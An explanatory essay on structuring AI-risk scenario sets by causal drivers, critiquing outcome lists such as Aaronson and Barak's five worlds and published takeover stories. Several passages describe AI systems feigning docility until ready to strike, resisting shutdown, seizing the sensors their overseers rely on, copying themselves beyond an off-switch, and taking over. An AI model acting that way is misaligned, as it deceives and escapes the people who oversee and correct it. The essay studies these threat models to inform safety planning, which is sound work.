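# Structuring AI scenario sets by causal drivers instead of outcomes

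## What a scenario set is and what it is for

A scenario is a description of a possible future that a planner uses to test a plan. Unlike a forecast, it can be useful even if the planner doesn't believe it will come true. A scenario set is a group of scenarios that planners use together. Armed forces and oil companies have built such sets since the middle of the twentieth century, and people who plan for advanced artificial intelligence adopted the practice more recently. They have to make decisions now that depend on unknowns, such as how fast the technology will improve and whether governments will regulate it.

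Spaniol and Rowland (2019) found in *Defining scenario* that definitions of the word share most of their parts, although scholars of the subject have long complained that nobody agrees what it means. They searched a library of books, papers and reports for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words in them. In these definitions, a scenario concerns the future and deals with forces outside its users' control. It is plausible, does not contradict itself and has the form of a story. It also belongs to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. Most of the library came from the workshop tradition associated with Shell, which probably partly explains why the definitions require a story. Other planners often use just a combination of assumptions.

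### AI alignment and alignment strategy

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs score well on some measure, and a system can score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a system that learns from human graders may learn to tell them what they like to hear. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended. The damage is usually small in a simple chatbot, but it could be very large in a system that writes software, runs experiments and handles money for days without supervision. Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose the ability to correct or switch off such systems.

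Alignment strategy is the choice of what to do about this: which research to fund, how long to test a system before release, what rules to press for, and whether to slow down. The right choice depends on facts that nobody has yet established. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a small example of planning under this uncertainty (quoted in Katzke's 2024 review for Convergence Analysis, a research group). The company considers an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic case for how hard alignment will be, and plans work on safety techniques and on ways of measuring safety. If alignment is easy, the measurements show that systems are safe. If it is very hard, the techniques fail, and the company can use the measurements to convince everyone else of the danger. Difficulty is therefore a strategic parameter, meaning a feature of the world that determines which strategies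 are suitable.

### Drivers, intermediate states, outcomes and levers

Suppose several companies are competing to release the most capable AI system, and the pressure leads each to spend less time on testing. Shorter tests miss more faults, which raises the chance that somebody deploys a misaligned system. Competition is a driver, an uncertain factor that helps cause the outcomes of interest and can take two or more values, such as strong and weak. Testing time is an intermediate state because drivers cause it and it in turn causes outcomes. The deployment of a misaligned system is an outcome, a result the planner cares about. Suppose a government is also considering a rule that no company may release a system until it has passed a fixed programme of tests. For that government, the rule is a lever, a factor the planner can change.

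The same rule is not a lever for a company. A company may try to influence the law but cannot make it, so it has to plan for worlds with and without the rule. Whether something is outside the users' control therefore depends on who the users are. Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, points out that a feature of the world that is rigid for one actor may be a lever for another. A few features, such as how general intelligence relates to agency, are rigid for everyone.

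| Factor | One AI developer | A government that regulates AI | A foundation that funds alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | Driver | Driver, or partly a lever if competition policy reaches it | Driver |
| Length of testing before release | Lever for its own systems; intermediate state for its rivals' | Intermediate state | Intermediate state |
| Legal testing rule | Driver | Lever | Driver |
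| Deployment of a misaligned system | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |

The developer's column has two drivers, competition (strong or weak) and the testing rule (present or absent). A configuration is one choice of value for every driver in the set, so these two drivers give four configurations, and describing what happens under each produces a set of four scenarios. The company can then try a plan against them, such as holding back every new model until it has completed six months of tests. Where competition is weak, the delay does little harm, whether or not there is a rule. Where competition is strong and the law requires tests of similar length, rivals wait as well. Where competition is strong and there is no rule, a rival releases first, and the company loses customers and perhaps its influence over the rest of the industry. The company can therefore see that the plan causes problems only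 when strong competition is combined with the absence of a testing rule.

It could not have found this by looking at one driver at a time. Katzke gives another example of drivers interacting, involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If we consider only timing, a later arrival looks safer. But if alignment turns out to be easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and an early arrival might be better.

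### Exploratory scenarios, normative scenarios and forecasts

Answers to different questions about the future are easy to confuse. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts studies of the future by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, exploratory and normative thinking.

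In the testing example, a forecaster estimates the probability that some company will deploy a misaligned system by 2030. Someone writing an exploratory scenario starts from causes and works forward, asking what happens to testing if competition grows and no government acts, and what follows from that. Someone writing a normative scenario starts from a fixed end, such as every leading developer submitting its systems to independent tests in 2030, and works back to determine who had to agree to what, and by when. Planners call this backcasting.

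Writers on AI risk have their own names for paths with a fixed end. A threat model describes a path to catastrophe, and a theory of victory describes a path to avoiding it. Fewer theories of victory than threat models have been published, but Katzke suspects they are the better guide, since designing a strategy to reach one outcome is more straightforward than designing one to avoid many.

Not everyone separates forecasts from scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as a type of scenario because many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who did much to establish the term, would have disagreed. The narrower usage, which excludes predictions, is safer for testing plans because a manager who mistakes four scenarios for four predictions will pick the likeliest and prepare for that one. Some works are borderline, such as *AI 2027*, a single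 detailed story about AI progress published in 2025, which includes many dated numbers so that it could be checked later.

### Where the methods came from

Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the American military, from 1948 to 1961, and wrote there about how a nuclear war might start and proceed. According to the accounts Spaniol and Rowland collect, the humorist Leo Rosten proposed calling each of these stories a "scenario", a word Hollywood had dropped in favour of "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting.

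In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded the school of *La Prospective*, which Michel Godet later extended. Its members started from the future people wanted. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford contrasts this focus on preferred futures with Shell's focus on plausible ones and with a third family of methods that uses probabilities. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky separately devised morphological analysis in the 1940s to list every possible form of a thing, such as a jet engine, by combining the options for each of its parts. Defence planners later applied it to possible futures.

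Shell turned to scenarios because it was disappointed with its own planning. According to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the company introduced a planning system in 1965 that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that past trends would continue. A study of the year 2000 then indicated that oil would change from a buyers' to a sellers' market, which cast doubt on any plan based on past growth. Pierre Wack, who was working for Shell in France, borrowed Kahn's approach and combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, into four scenarios. He later dismissed such "first-generation" scenarios as combinations of the obvious that gave managers nothing to act on. Shell nevertheless continued with the method, testing it from 1971 and using it across the whole group from 1973, the year of the oil crisis.

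AI researchers first tried something closer to a roadmap. At a 2009 workshop, thirteen specialists tried to agree on a path to human-level AI, but each tended to favour the path that suited their own research. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) proposed replacing the roadmap with a network of scenarios joined by causal links.

### Why forecasts of AI seemed insufficient, and how they have done since

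Wack complained that forecasters assume tomorrow will resemble today. He did not think they were usually wrong, but he thought their forecasts failed when large changes came, which is when planners need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent economists' groups was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Katzke's review for Convergence Analysis makes a similar argument about AI, with evidence about each group one might ask for a forecast. In a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, respondents disagreed so widely that few of them could be right, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. Experienced forecasters had no class of past events from which to take a base rate. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, the combined forecasts only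 narrowly beat chance. Two other analysts, looking at a different set of AI questions, thought "narrowly" was too harsh but agreed that AI questions are harder to forecast than most. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and gave them months to persuade one another, but the two groups ended about as far apart on the risk of extinction from AI as they began.

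The wording of a question can greatly change the forecasts people give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked, cites a survey by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Part of this gap is real, since companies need time to put a capability to use, but 69 years seems too long for that to be the whole explanation. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey one year before.

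Some of the 2022 questions now have answers. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. An AI system reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI tests, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In earlier contests, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress, but experts underestimated it more. A planner in 2022 therefore had no good way to know which group to trust. People who were more accurate on the short-run questions also did not tend toward any particular view of the long-run risk.

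More recent results are mostly similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their scenario's quantitative predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

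This changes Katzke's argument more than it refutes it. Planners can correct for an error that mostly runs in one direction. On Todd's account, someone who had read the company leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen would have done rather well. For the speed of technical progress, the case against relying on forecasts is therefore weaker than it looked in 2024, but it is stronger elsewhere. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known set of predictions for 2026 and found that the technical ones had largely held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture had not. Nardo adds that these non-technical factors increasingly shape how AI will go. Competition between companies and the passage of a testing rule belong in this less predictable group.

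A good forecast can also leave a planner unsure what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They add that forecasts can alter what they describe, since a prediction that AGI is close attracts money and talent, which may bring it closer.

Planners still need forecasts, which are getting cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports Metaculus results in which a team of AI forecasting programs trailed professional forecasters by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. A planner can now have hundreds of narrow questions answered at little expense and has to decide which ones are worth asking. Katzke's proposal for Convergence Analysis is to use the scenarios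 to choose them. A strategy will seldom work in every scenario, so the planner needs to know the likelihood of those in which it fails. For the company with the six-month testing plan, the question is whether competition will stay strong with no testing rule in force. The company can put that question to forecasters. It can also choose a signpost, such as the defeat of a testing bill in the legislature. A signpost is an observable event showing that a driver has taken a value or that an assumption of the plan is failing.

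## Testing a list of AI futures for mixed causes and outcomes

Because the four scenarios in the earlier example varied only the same two drivers, the company could see where its six-month testing plan would fail. Many published lists of AI futures have no such structure. A planner might work from a list of rapid progress, an arms race between states, mass unemployment, and AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people would reject make the decisions that matter most. All four are worth worrying about, but the first two are causes, the last two are results, and all of them could happen in the same decade. If the planner checks the testing plan against this list, the plan looks useful against takeover and irrelevant to unemployment, but the planner still does not know which facts should lead the company to drop it.

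### The five tests

A planner can find such faults by asking five questions about a list, without knowing how its writers put it together.

To check whether all the items vary the same factors, the planner writes the factors across the top of a page, gives each item a row and fills in the values. The company's set passes because every scenario has a value for competition and a value for the testing rule. The four-item list fails because "rapid progress" gives a value for the speed of AI development but not for employment, while "mass unemployment" gives one for employment but not for speed. If a plan does better under one of these items than another, the planner can't trace the difference to a cause. The five AI scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, pass more loosely. The centre places them on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of the most advanced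 development, but acknowledges that the axes are not precisely defined and the positions are approximate.

The list also fails the test of whether one item can cause another, since an arms race can speed up progress and rapid progress can put people out of work. A planner who treats a cause and its effect as rival futures will prepare for them separately, and may spend heavily on the effect when acting on the cause would have been cheaper. In the company's set, strong competition with a testing rule and strong competition without one are alternatives for the same period, so neither can cause the other within it. This test applies to whole items, and the drivers behind them may well influence each other, as when strong competition makes legislators reluctant to pass a rule.

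One test is whether two items on the list can both be true. A forecaster could reasonably give rapid progress a 60% chance, an arms race 40%, mass unemployment 30% and takeover 10%. These add up to 140% because the items overlap. Adding even two of them can mislead. If an arms race and mass unemployment have a 20% chance of happening together, the chance of at least one is 40 + 30 − 20 = 50%, not the 70% that simple addition gives. The company's four scenarios cannot overlap, so it can add the probabilities of those in which its plan fails.

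One test is whether every plausible future fits at least one item. The four-item list fails because it omits slow progress with modest gains in productivity. The company's set passes if the company defines "strong" competition, since every level of competition then counts as either strong or not. Adding an item called "other" makes a forecaster's probabilities add up, but it doesn't help a planner, who cannot test a plan against an unspecified future.

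An item fails this test if it already includes the success or failure of the plan being evaluated. In a scenario called "AI takeover", every plan to prevent takeover has failed by definition, so good and bad plans get the same score. "Strong competition without a testing rule", by contrast, leaves the result open. Whether a list passes depends partly on the plan. Mass unemployment is a fair background condition for a laboratory planning its alignment research, but not for a labour ministry whose retraining programme is meant to prevent it. This test matters most for comparing plans. A set that omits some futures can still distinguish good plans from bad ones in the futures it covers, but a set can't do this at all if every item has the result built in.

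### Five Worlds of AI

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak named five possible futures. They took the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 named five worlds for the possible answers to some open questions about computation and cryptography.

In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls, perhaps because costs rise too fast or because politics blocks it, as many people think happened to nuclear power. In Futurama, AI causes a revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and AI systems remain tools that do much more good than harm. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology leads to mass surveillance, lost jobs and entrenched inequality. In Singularia, AI systems improve themselves without human help, become something like a new species, and treat people kindly. In Paperclipalypse, they become just as powerful, but humanity dies out because they are hostile or indifferent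 to it.

This list is built from two factors, how far AI goes and whether people fare well or badly. Every world has a value for how far AI goes, and all but AI-Fizzle have a clear value for how people fare, so the list nearly passes the test of shared factors. But how people fare is an outcome, and it is the main difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia and between Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

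Aaronson and Barak also accept that humanity could move from one world to another, and they see regulation in Futurama as partly a way to stop it turning into AI-Dystopia. In Paperclipalypse, they describe systems that pretend to be docile tools, like those in Futurama, until they are ready to strike. Until then, a planner would see every outward sign of Futurama, and no signpost would distinguish the two worlds in time unless researchers could look inside the systems.

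Aaronson and Barak's five AI worlds can overlap, unlike Impagliazzo's worlds, which matched mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. Aaronson and Barak note that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) still had to choose between them, and 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. Someone who expects a rich, unequal and heavily monitored society with cheap medicine could choose either Futurama or AI-Dystopia. The 3.6-point gap between those two therefore partly reflects how forecasters expect people to feel about the future.

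The list also omits some futures, as its writers acknowledge, because they chose extreme cases. The physicist John Preskill asked in a comment where the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit. Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers cyborg life heaven, hell or neither. A planner would have to make that value judgment before knowing which scenario applied.

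The most damaging failure is that the definitions of two worlds determine what regulation can achieve in them. Aaronson and Barak consider what regulation would do in each world. In Singularia it would be superfluous, except perhaps to speed AI up. In Paperclipalypse anything short of the most draconian measures might be futile, since ordinary rules would delay the end by a few years at most. They conclude that, for methodological reasons alone, one might want to concentrate on the other worlds. But Paperclipalypse is defined as the world where whatever people tried did not work. Singularia is defined as the world where things went well, "whether by careful design" or by luck, so a foundation cannot use it to find out whether careful design was needed.

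A planner can repair this pair by removing the endings and keeping the shared beginning, in which AI systems improve themselves and act in the world on their own. The planner can then add a driver for how hard alignment is, with three values: easy, solvable with a few more years of work, and out of reach. A regulation that delays such systems by three years is a waste if alignment is easy and probably futile if it is out of reach. In the middle case, which the original list omits, the regulation could determine whether people survive.

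### Four sources of catastrophic risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides its subject into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and gives each a type of cause. Malicious use comes from people's intentions, the race from a competitive environment, organisational risks from accidents, and rogue AIs from the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than people. The paper calls all four "risk sources". The list is reasonable as a list of sources, but problems arise when a planner uses the four headings as alternative futures.

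Hendrycks and colleagues describe how one risk can cause another. An AI race might lead a company to save money on information security, so that one of its systems leaks to someone with bad intentions. Or a race and a weak safety culture might together lead a research team to mistake general gains in capability for gains in safety. Development then speeds up, which intensifies the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, and eventually the company releases a powerful one and loses control of it. In this second example, an AI race produces a rogue AI, with poor organisational safety as an intermediate state.

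Treating the four as alternatives can misdirect money. Suppose a foundation asks experts to divide the total risk, and they assign 40% to rogue AIs and 20% to the race. The foundation might conclude that solving the control problem would do twice as much good as ending the race. But if the race causes half of the rogue-AI risk, ending it would remove that 20% as well as the 20% assigned to the race itself, for a total of 40%, the same as solving the control problem.

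The headings also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues count the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, though such an agent is also a rogue AI. The speaker in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to act on its own. On this view, misuse and misalignment look much the same after the first step. This seems right, and it suggests that monitoring and containment would help in both cases. But the first step still matters for prevention. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist, but it won't prevent a system from going wrong while serving an honest customer.

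Katzke, in the review for Convergence Analysis, thinks these four categories probably include every plausible path to an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. But they leave out futures that go well, although Hendrycks and colleagues add a short positive vision to each section.

A planner can make better use of the four sources by treating them as drivers with two values each: many or few people able and willing to cause mass harm, a strong or weak race, careless or careful developers, and systems that are hard or easy to control. This gives 16 configurations, some less likely than others because a race tends to make developers careless. The story of the lost system belongs in the configurations where the race is strong, developers are careless and systems are hard to control. The planner can then ask which of those three drivers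 would have to change for the story to end differently.

### Rebuilding takeover stories on shared drivers

Stories about AI takeover are hard to compare when they differ in many ways at once. In 2021, two researchers sorted seven of the better-known ones by three drivers: whether capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems are misaligned. In outer misalignment, developers reward a system for the wrong thing and it pursues that thing. For example, a system rewarded for lowering reported crime might make crimes harder to report. In inner misalignment, the system acquires some other goal during training, such as avoiding being switched off, and may behave well only while that serves the goal.

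In the classic story, often called "brain in a box" and familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single system rapidly surpasses people at everything. The story has an outer and an inner version. In Andrew Critch's Flash Economy, several systems do so within months and divide the economy's industries among themselves. Critch's Production Web unfolds more slowly. In the version in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), software replaces managers and then whole workforces, until automated companies trade mostly with one another and use up the land, water and oxygen that people need.

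Paul Christiano wrote three of the seven scenarios. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, systems that pursue easily measured goals gradually gain influence until people lose most of their control. In part 2, systems that have learned goals of their own turn on people during a crisis. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, systems try to make the world look good to human judges, and eventually seize the sensors the judges rely on. In Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff* story, progress is gradual, but one project pulls ahead until nobody can resist it.

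| Speed and number of systems | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump, one system | Brain in a box, outer version | Brain in a box, inner version |
| Sudden jump, many systems | Flash Economy | Empty |
| Gradual progress, one system | Soft takeoff (type left open) | Soft takeoff (type left open) |
| Gradual progress, many systems | What failure looks like, part 1; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web | What failure looks like, part 2 |

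One of the eight cells is empty because none of the seven stories has many systems that suddenly jump ahead with goals nobody meant to give them. Such a future seems possible, since a breakthrough could leak to five laboratories in a month and each could train a system that conceals its goals. It might also need a different plan from the Flash Economy, where an inspector could see the danger in the training objective, which is roughly to maximise production. In the empty cell, the objective might look harmless, so requiring developers to disclose their objectives would help much less.

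Three stories share one cell, so either a planner can treat them as one or a driver is missing. The two researchers separated them by how closely the training measure matches what people want. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the match is fairly close, and some people may survive with little power. In the Production Web, the measure is crude, and extinction is the likely outcome. A crude measure also causes more visible accidents along the way, so competition has to be stronger to explain why companies continue despite them.

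A follow-up analysis developed this point about competition further. The gradual stories are believable only if competition is strong, because companies in them keep deploying dangerous systems for years while warnings accumulate. The sudden stories don't need strong competition, since nobody has time to react after release. A government that can weaken competition should therefore expect the most benefit if progress is gradual. If progress is sudden, weaker competition can help only before release.

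The follow-up also considered how well developers can correct misbehaviour with piecemeal fixes. The problem goes away if fixes always work, and early accidents may frighten people into stopping if they never do. The most dangerous case may lie in between, where fixes work well enough on weaker systems to build confidence and then fail on a powerful one. A planner who gave this driver only the values "easy" and "hard" would miss this middle case.

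The table passes the test of shared factors and separates futures that a planner might otherwise confuse. But every story in it ends in takeover, so a planner cannot use it to see which plans prevent one. Adding "aligned" as a third value of the alignment driver would bring the table to twelve cells, and the four new cells would have no stories. The planner would also have to remove the endings from the existing stories. Even then, misalignment would be a suitable driver only for some plans. A company planning how to monitor and contain its systems can treat misalignment as a condition to prepare for, but for a research programme that aims to align them, misalignment would mean that the programme itself had failed.

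### Decision trees and separate classifications

TASRA, the taxonomy that contains the Production Web, is another kind of repair. Critch and Russell wanted a classification that left no harm out, so they borrowed from fault tree analysis. A safety engineer starts a fault tree with the failure to avoid, splits it using a question whose answers cover every possibility, and then splits each branch the same way. If every split is complete, the final branches together cover every case. Critch and Russell start with society-scale harm caused by AI technology and ask up to five questions about the people who created the technology.

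| Question about the creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group mainly accountable? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do they expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend harm to anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Do they act mainly for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

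Critch and Russell's tree covers every harm of this kind and gives each only one place, but they warn that this does not make a classification useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would not help anyone understand them. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. This led them to harms that no single party caused, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes.

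TASRA is limited as a scenario set, however, because it sorts harms, and one future can contain many harms. In the same year, a state might deploy autonomous weapons, a research prototype might escape from a university, and a dozen firms' algorithms might crash a market. Each harm fits only one of the six types, but a future can include several types, so a planner cannot divide 100% probability among them as if they were rival futures. The tree also starts from harm, which leaves out every future in which none occurs.

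The AI Risk Repository, based at MIT, separates causes from effects by classifying risks in two ways. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected the risks from published frameworks, and the March 2026 edition lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, with an "other" value for each. The domain classification records the kind of hazard or harm, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains such as loss of privacy or AI pursuing its own goals. A planner can look up, for example, every weapons-development risk that humans cause intentionally after deployment.

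The second classification still includes some causes. Its subdomains include "competitive dynamics", which covers AI races, and "governance failure", alongside results such as greater inequality. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. It lists 13 categories of risk, drawn from 86 papers, separately from 50 sources of risk, but the categories include governance failures and a security category that covers arms races. This overlap may be hard to avoid. An arms race is an intermediate state that many people want to prevent for its own sake, and it also causes other harms, so it could reasonably appear in both lists.

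Even if the repository fully separated causes from outcomes, its causal classification would not generate scenarios, because it covers who caused a harm and when, not drivers such as the speed of progress, which make many harms more or less likely. Slattery and colleagues also say they could not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how the risks interact.

### What outcome lists do well

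None of this shows that people should stop making lists of outcomes. For several purposes they are better than a table of drivers.

Aaronson and Barak's list fails most of the tests, but such lists communicate well. People are more likely to remember "Paperclipalypse" than "gradual progress, many systems, outer misalignment". Aaronson and Barak assigned no probabilities and said they hoped to help the debate about risk by making assumptions explicit. One reader immediately used the scenario names to explain why two camps in AI safety disagree, observing that one worries about Futurama turning into AI-Dystopia while the other worries about getting Paperclipalypse instead of Singularia.

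Engineers need to know which hazards to prevent, and a hazard missing from the list is a much bigger problem for them than one that appears twice. If a team checks the same weakness under both "security" and "misuse", it loses perhaps an hour. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covered only 8 of their 24 subdomains, and they suggest that developers use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews.

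A deeper defence of outcome lists is that planners may not know the causes, and so may choose the wrong drivers. If disaster comes from a cause nobody thought of, a table of drivers will omit it, whereas "people permanently lose control of AI systems" covers every path to that outcome. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that arguments for a sudden loss of control seldom spell out the physical steps, because their proponents think it is the default result of building a superintelligence by any route. Some safeguards also work whatever the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international off-switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems worldwide, and its operators would not need to know whether an AI race or a terrorist had caused the emergency.

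This argument justifies keeping outcomes in view and asking what could lead to each one, but it does not remove the need for drivers. For example, an off-switch works only if governments cooperate and the systems have not copied themselves onto computers beyond its reach. Anyone deciding whether to spend money on a switch or on longer testing has to consider how likely those conditions are.

Threat models and theories of victory also start from an outcome, and for good reason. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into an account of how developers come to build a very powerful system and an account of how that system leads to catastrophe. Researchers need the account of catastrophe to find solutions, and the account of development to ensure those solutions apply to systems people actually build. Shah adds that both accounts should concern the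 same kind of system. A threat model that does this includes both causes and an outcome, but presents the outcome as the result of the causes.

Katzke suggests in the Convergence Analysis review that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Sustainability matters because even a small annual risk accumulates. If a strategy holds the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A good theory of victory therefore has to keep reducing the risk, though a less ambitious one may buy time. Some theories also depend on the scenario. One that relies on technical alignment being easy will not work if alignment is hard, while strong international regulation may be worth pursuing in either case.

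Backcasting turns such an end into a plan. For the earlier goal of independent tests at every leading developer by 2030, the planner asks what must be true just before that date, then repeats the question for each earlier step until reaching the present. By 2029 the testers need trained staff and access to the systems. By 2028 the main countries need a law in force, so their legislators must agree by 2027 on which systems it covers. Trials of the tests must start now. The planner then marks the steps that others control, such as the vote on the law. Each marked step is a driver, and its deadline is a signpost. The fixed ending is harmless here because the planner uses it to find a route, not to judge whether the route will work.

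Overlap is likewise harmless in a checklist or a discussion, so it is fine for the British government to describe its own AI scenarios as "not mutually exclusive". Overlap does harm when someone adds probabilities across the items or compares plans by counting the items in which each succeeds. If a list had five variations on AI takeover and one scenario of economic stagnation, counting would make a plan against takeover look five times as important as a plan against stagnation. The way a list divides up the possibilities can also shift people's probability judgements.

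### Keeping both sides in one diagram: the bow-tie

Safety engineers in industries such as oil and aviation often need to consider causes and outcomes together, and many of them draw a bow-tie diagram. The diagram centers on one event, the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. Lines connect each possible cause on the left to the event, and the event to each possible consequence on the right. The engineer draws barriers across these lines. Those on the left could stop a cause from producing the event, and those on the right could prevent a consequence or make it less severe. The left half works much like a fault tree on its side.

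For an AI developer, the event might be that a misaligned system runs outside the company's control. A rushed release, a theft or a flawed training objective could cause it. The barriers on the left can include a minimum testing period, better security and outside audits. The consequences range from a few hours of disruption to permanent loss of control. The barriers on the right include monitoring, an off-switch, and an agreement that firms renting out computing power will not host the system.

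Of the items in the faulty four-item list, an arms race would go on the left of this diagram and takeover on the right. Mass unemployment would need another diagram, because it could result from AI systems that do exactly what their owners want.

Chin builds something close to a bow-tie for six catastrophic risks, with a hazard, an event and a consequence for each, and asks whether safeguards belong upstream or downstream. An AI-assisted biological attack calls for both, since developers can limit what a design tool can do and health authorities can prepare to contain an outbreak. Nearly all the measures against a sudden loss of control are upstream, such as halting development when systems approach dangerous levels of automated research. Most measures against a gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour and people slowly lose their autonomy, are downstream because the hazard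 is general capability, which people want.

Geopolitical risk fits Chin's scheme badly because the hazard is an already unstable world, where almost any event could set off a war. The case points to a general weakness of bow-ties, since a race between states or companies can act along several lines at once. It can shorten testing, reduce monitoring and make managers slow to shut a system down.

Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and a disaster. Each fails 10% of the time when competition is weak and 50% of the time when it is strong, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each barrier therefore fails 30% of the time on average, and an engineer who treats the three as independent will multiply 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 and expect all of them to fail in 2.7% of cases. But they all fail in 0.1% of cases under weak competition and 12.5% under strong competition, which averages 6.3%, more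 than twice the estimate. The engineer can avoid this error by drawing the bow-tie twice, once for each level of competition. Competition is then a driver that separates two scenarios, and the company can see that an extra barrier would reduce the risk far more under strong competition.

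## Starting from the decisions an alignment strategy has to make

Competition belonged in the bow-tie because it changed what the company should do. A planner can choose every driver in a scenario set the same way, by listing who is deciding and what their options are, then looking for facts that would change their choice. A factor that would change none of the choices can be left out, however much it matters to the future. For example, AI's effect on house prices may swing elections, but a laboratory deciding whether to publish a result can ignore it.

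### Choices and the drivers that could reverse them

A decision is a choice that a particular person or organisation can carry out, such as whether a foundation should spend its $20 million on alignment research or on a campaign for an enforced slowdown. "Should AI development slow down?" is not yet a decision, because no single person or organisation could carry out the answer.

The planner then varies one factor at a time, such as the speed of AI progress, and checks whether the better option changes. Suppose alignment needs five more years of research, and dangerously powerful systems are eight years away. The research can finish in time, so the foundation should fund it. If those systems are only three years away, the research will finish two years late. A campaign that wins a three-year delay then does more good than extra grants, unless the grants could themselves cut two years off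 the research.

Alignment difficulty can also reverse the decision. If the research needs only two years, the foundation doesn't need the campaign even when dangerous systems are three years away, and if the research needs thirty, a three-year delay won't be enough. Political will, meaning how willing governments and voters are to restrict AI despite the drawbacks, also matters. If no government would enforce a delay, the foundation would do better to fund research and hope it goes faster than expected.

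| Who decides | Choice | Drivers that could reverse it | How they reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Fund alignment research, or campaign for an enforced slowdown | Alignment difficulty, speed of progress, political will | The campaign is better if research would finish too late and governments would act |
| Foundation | Improve current training methods, or study how models work inside | Alignment difficulty, speed of progress | Harder problems favour the study of models; short deadlines favour current methods |
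| Research laboratory | Publish a result that helps both safety and capabilities, or restrict it | Number of leading actors, a developer's lead | Publishing is better if many developers need the safety benefit; restricting is better if a careful developer would lose its lead |
| Leading developer | Test a new model for six months, or release it now | The developer's lead | Testing costs little with a ten-month lead and a great deal with a three-month lead |
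| Government | Run one national AI project, or regulate separate companies | The country's lead, alignment difficulty | The project makes sense only with a long lead and systems that people can control |
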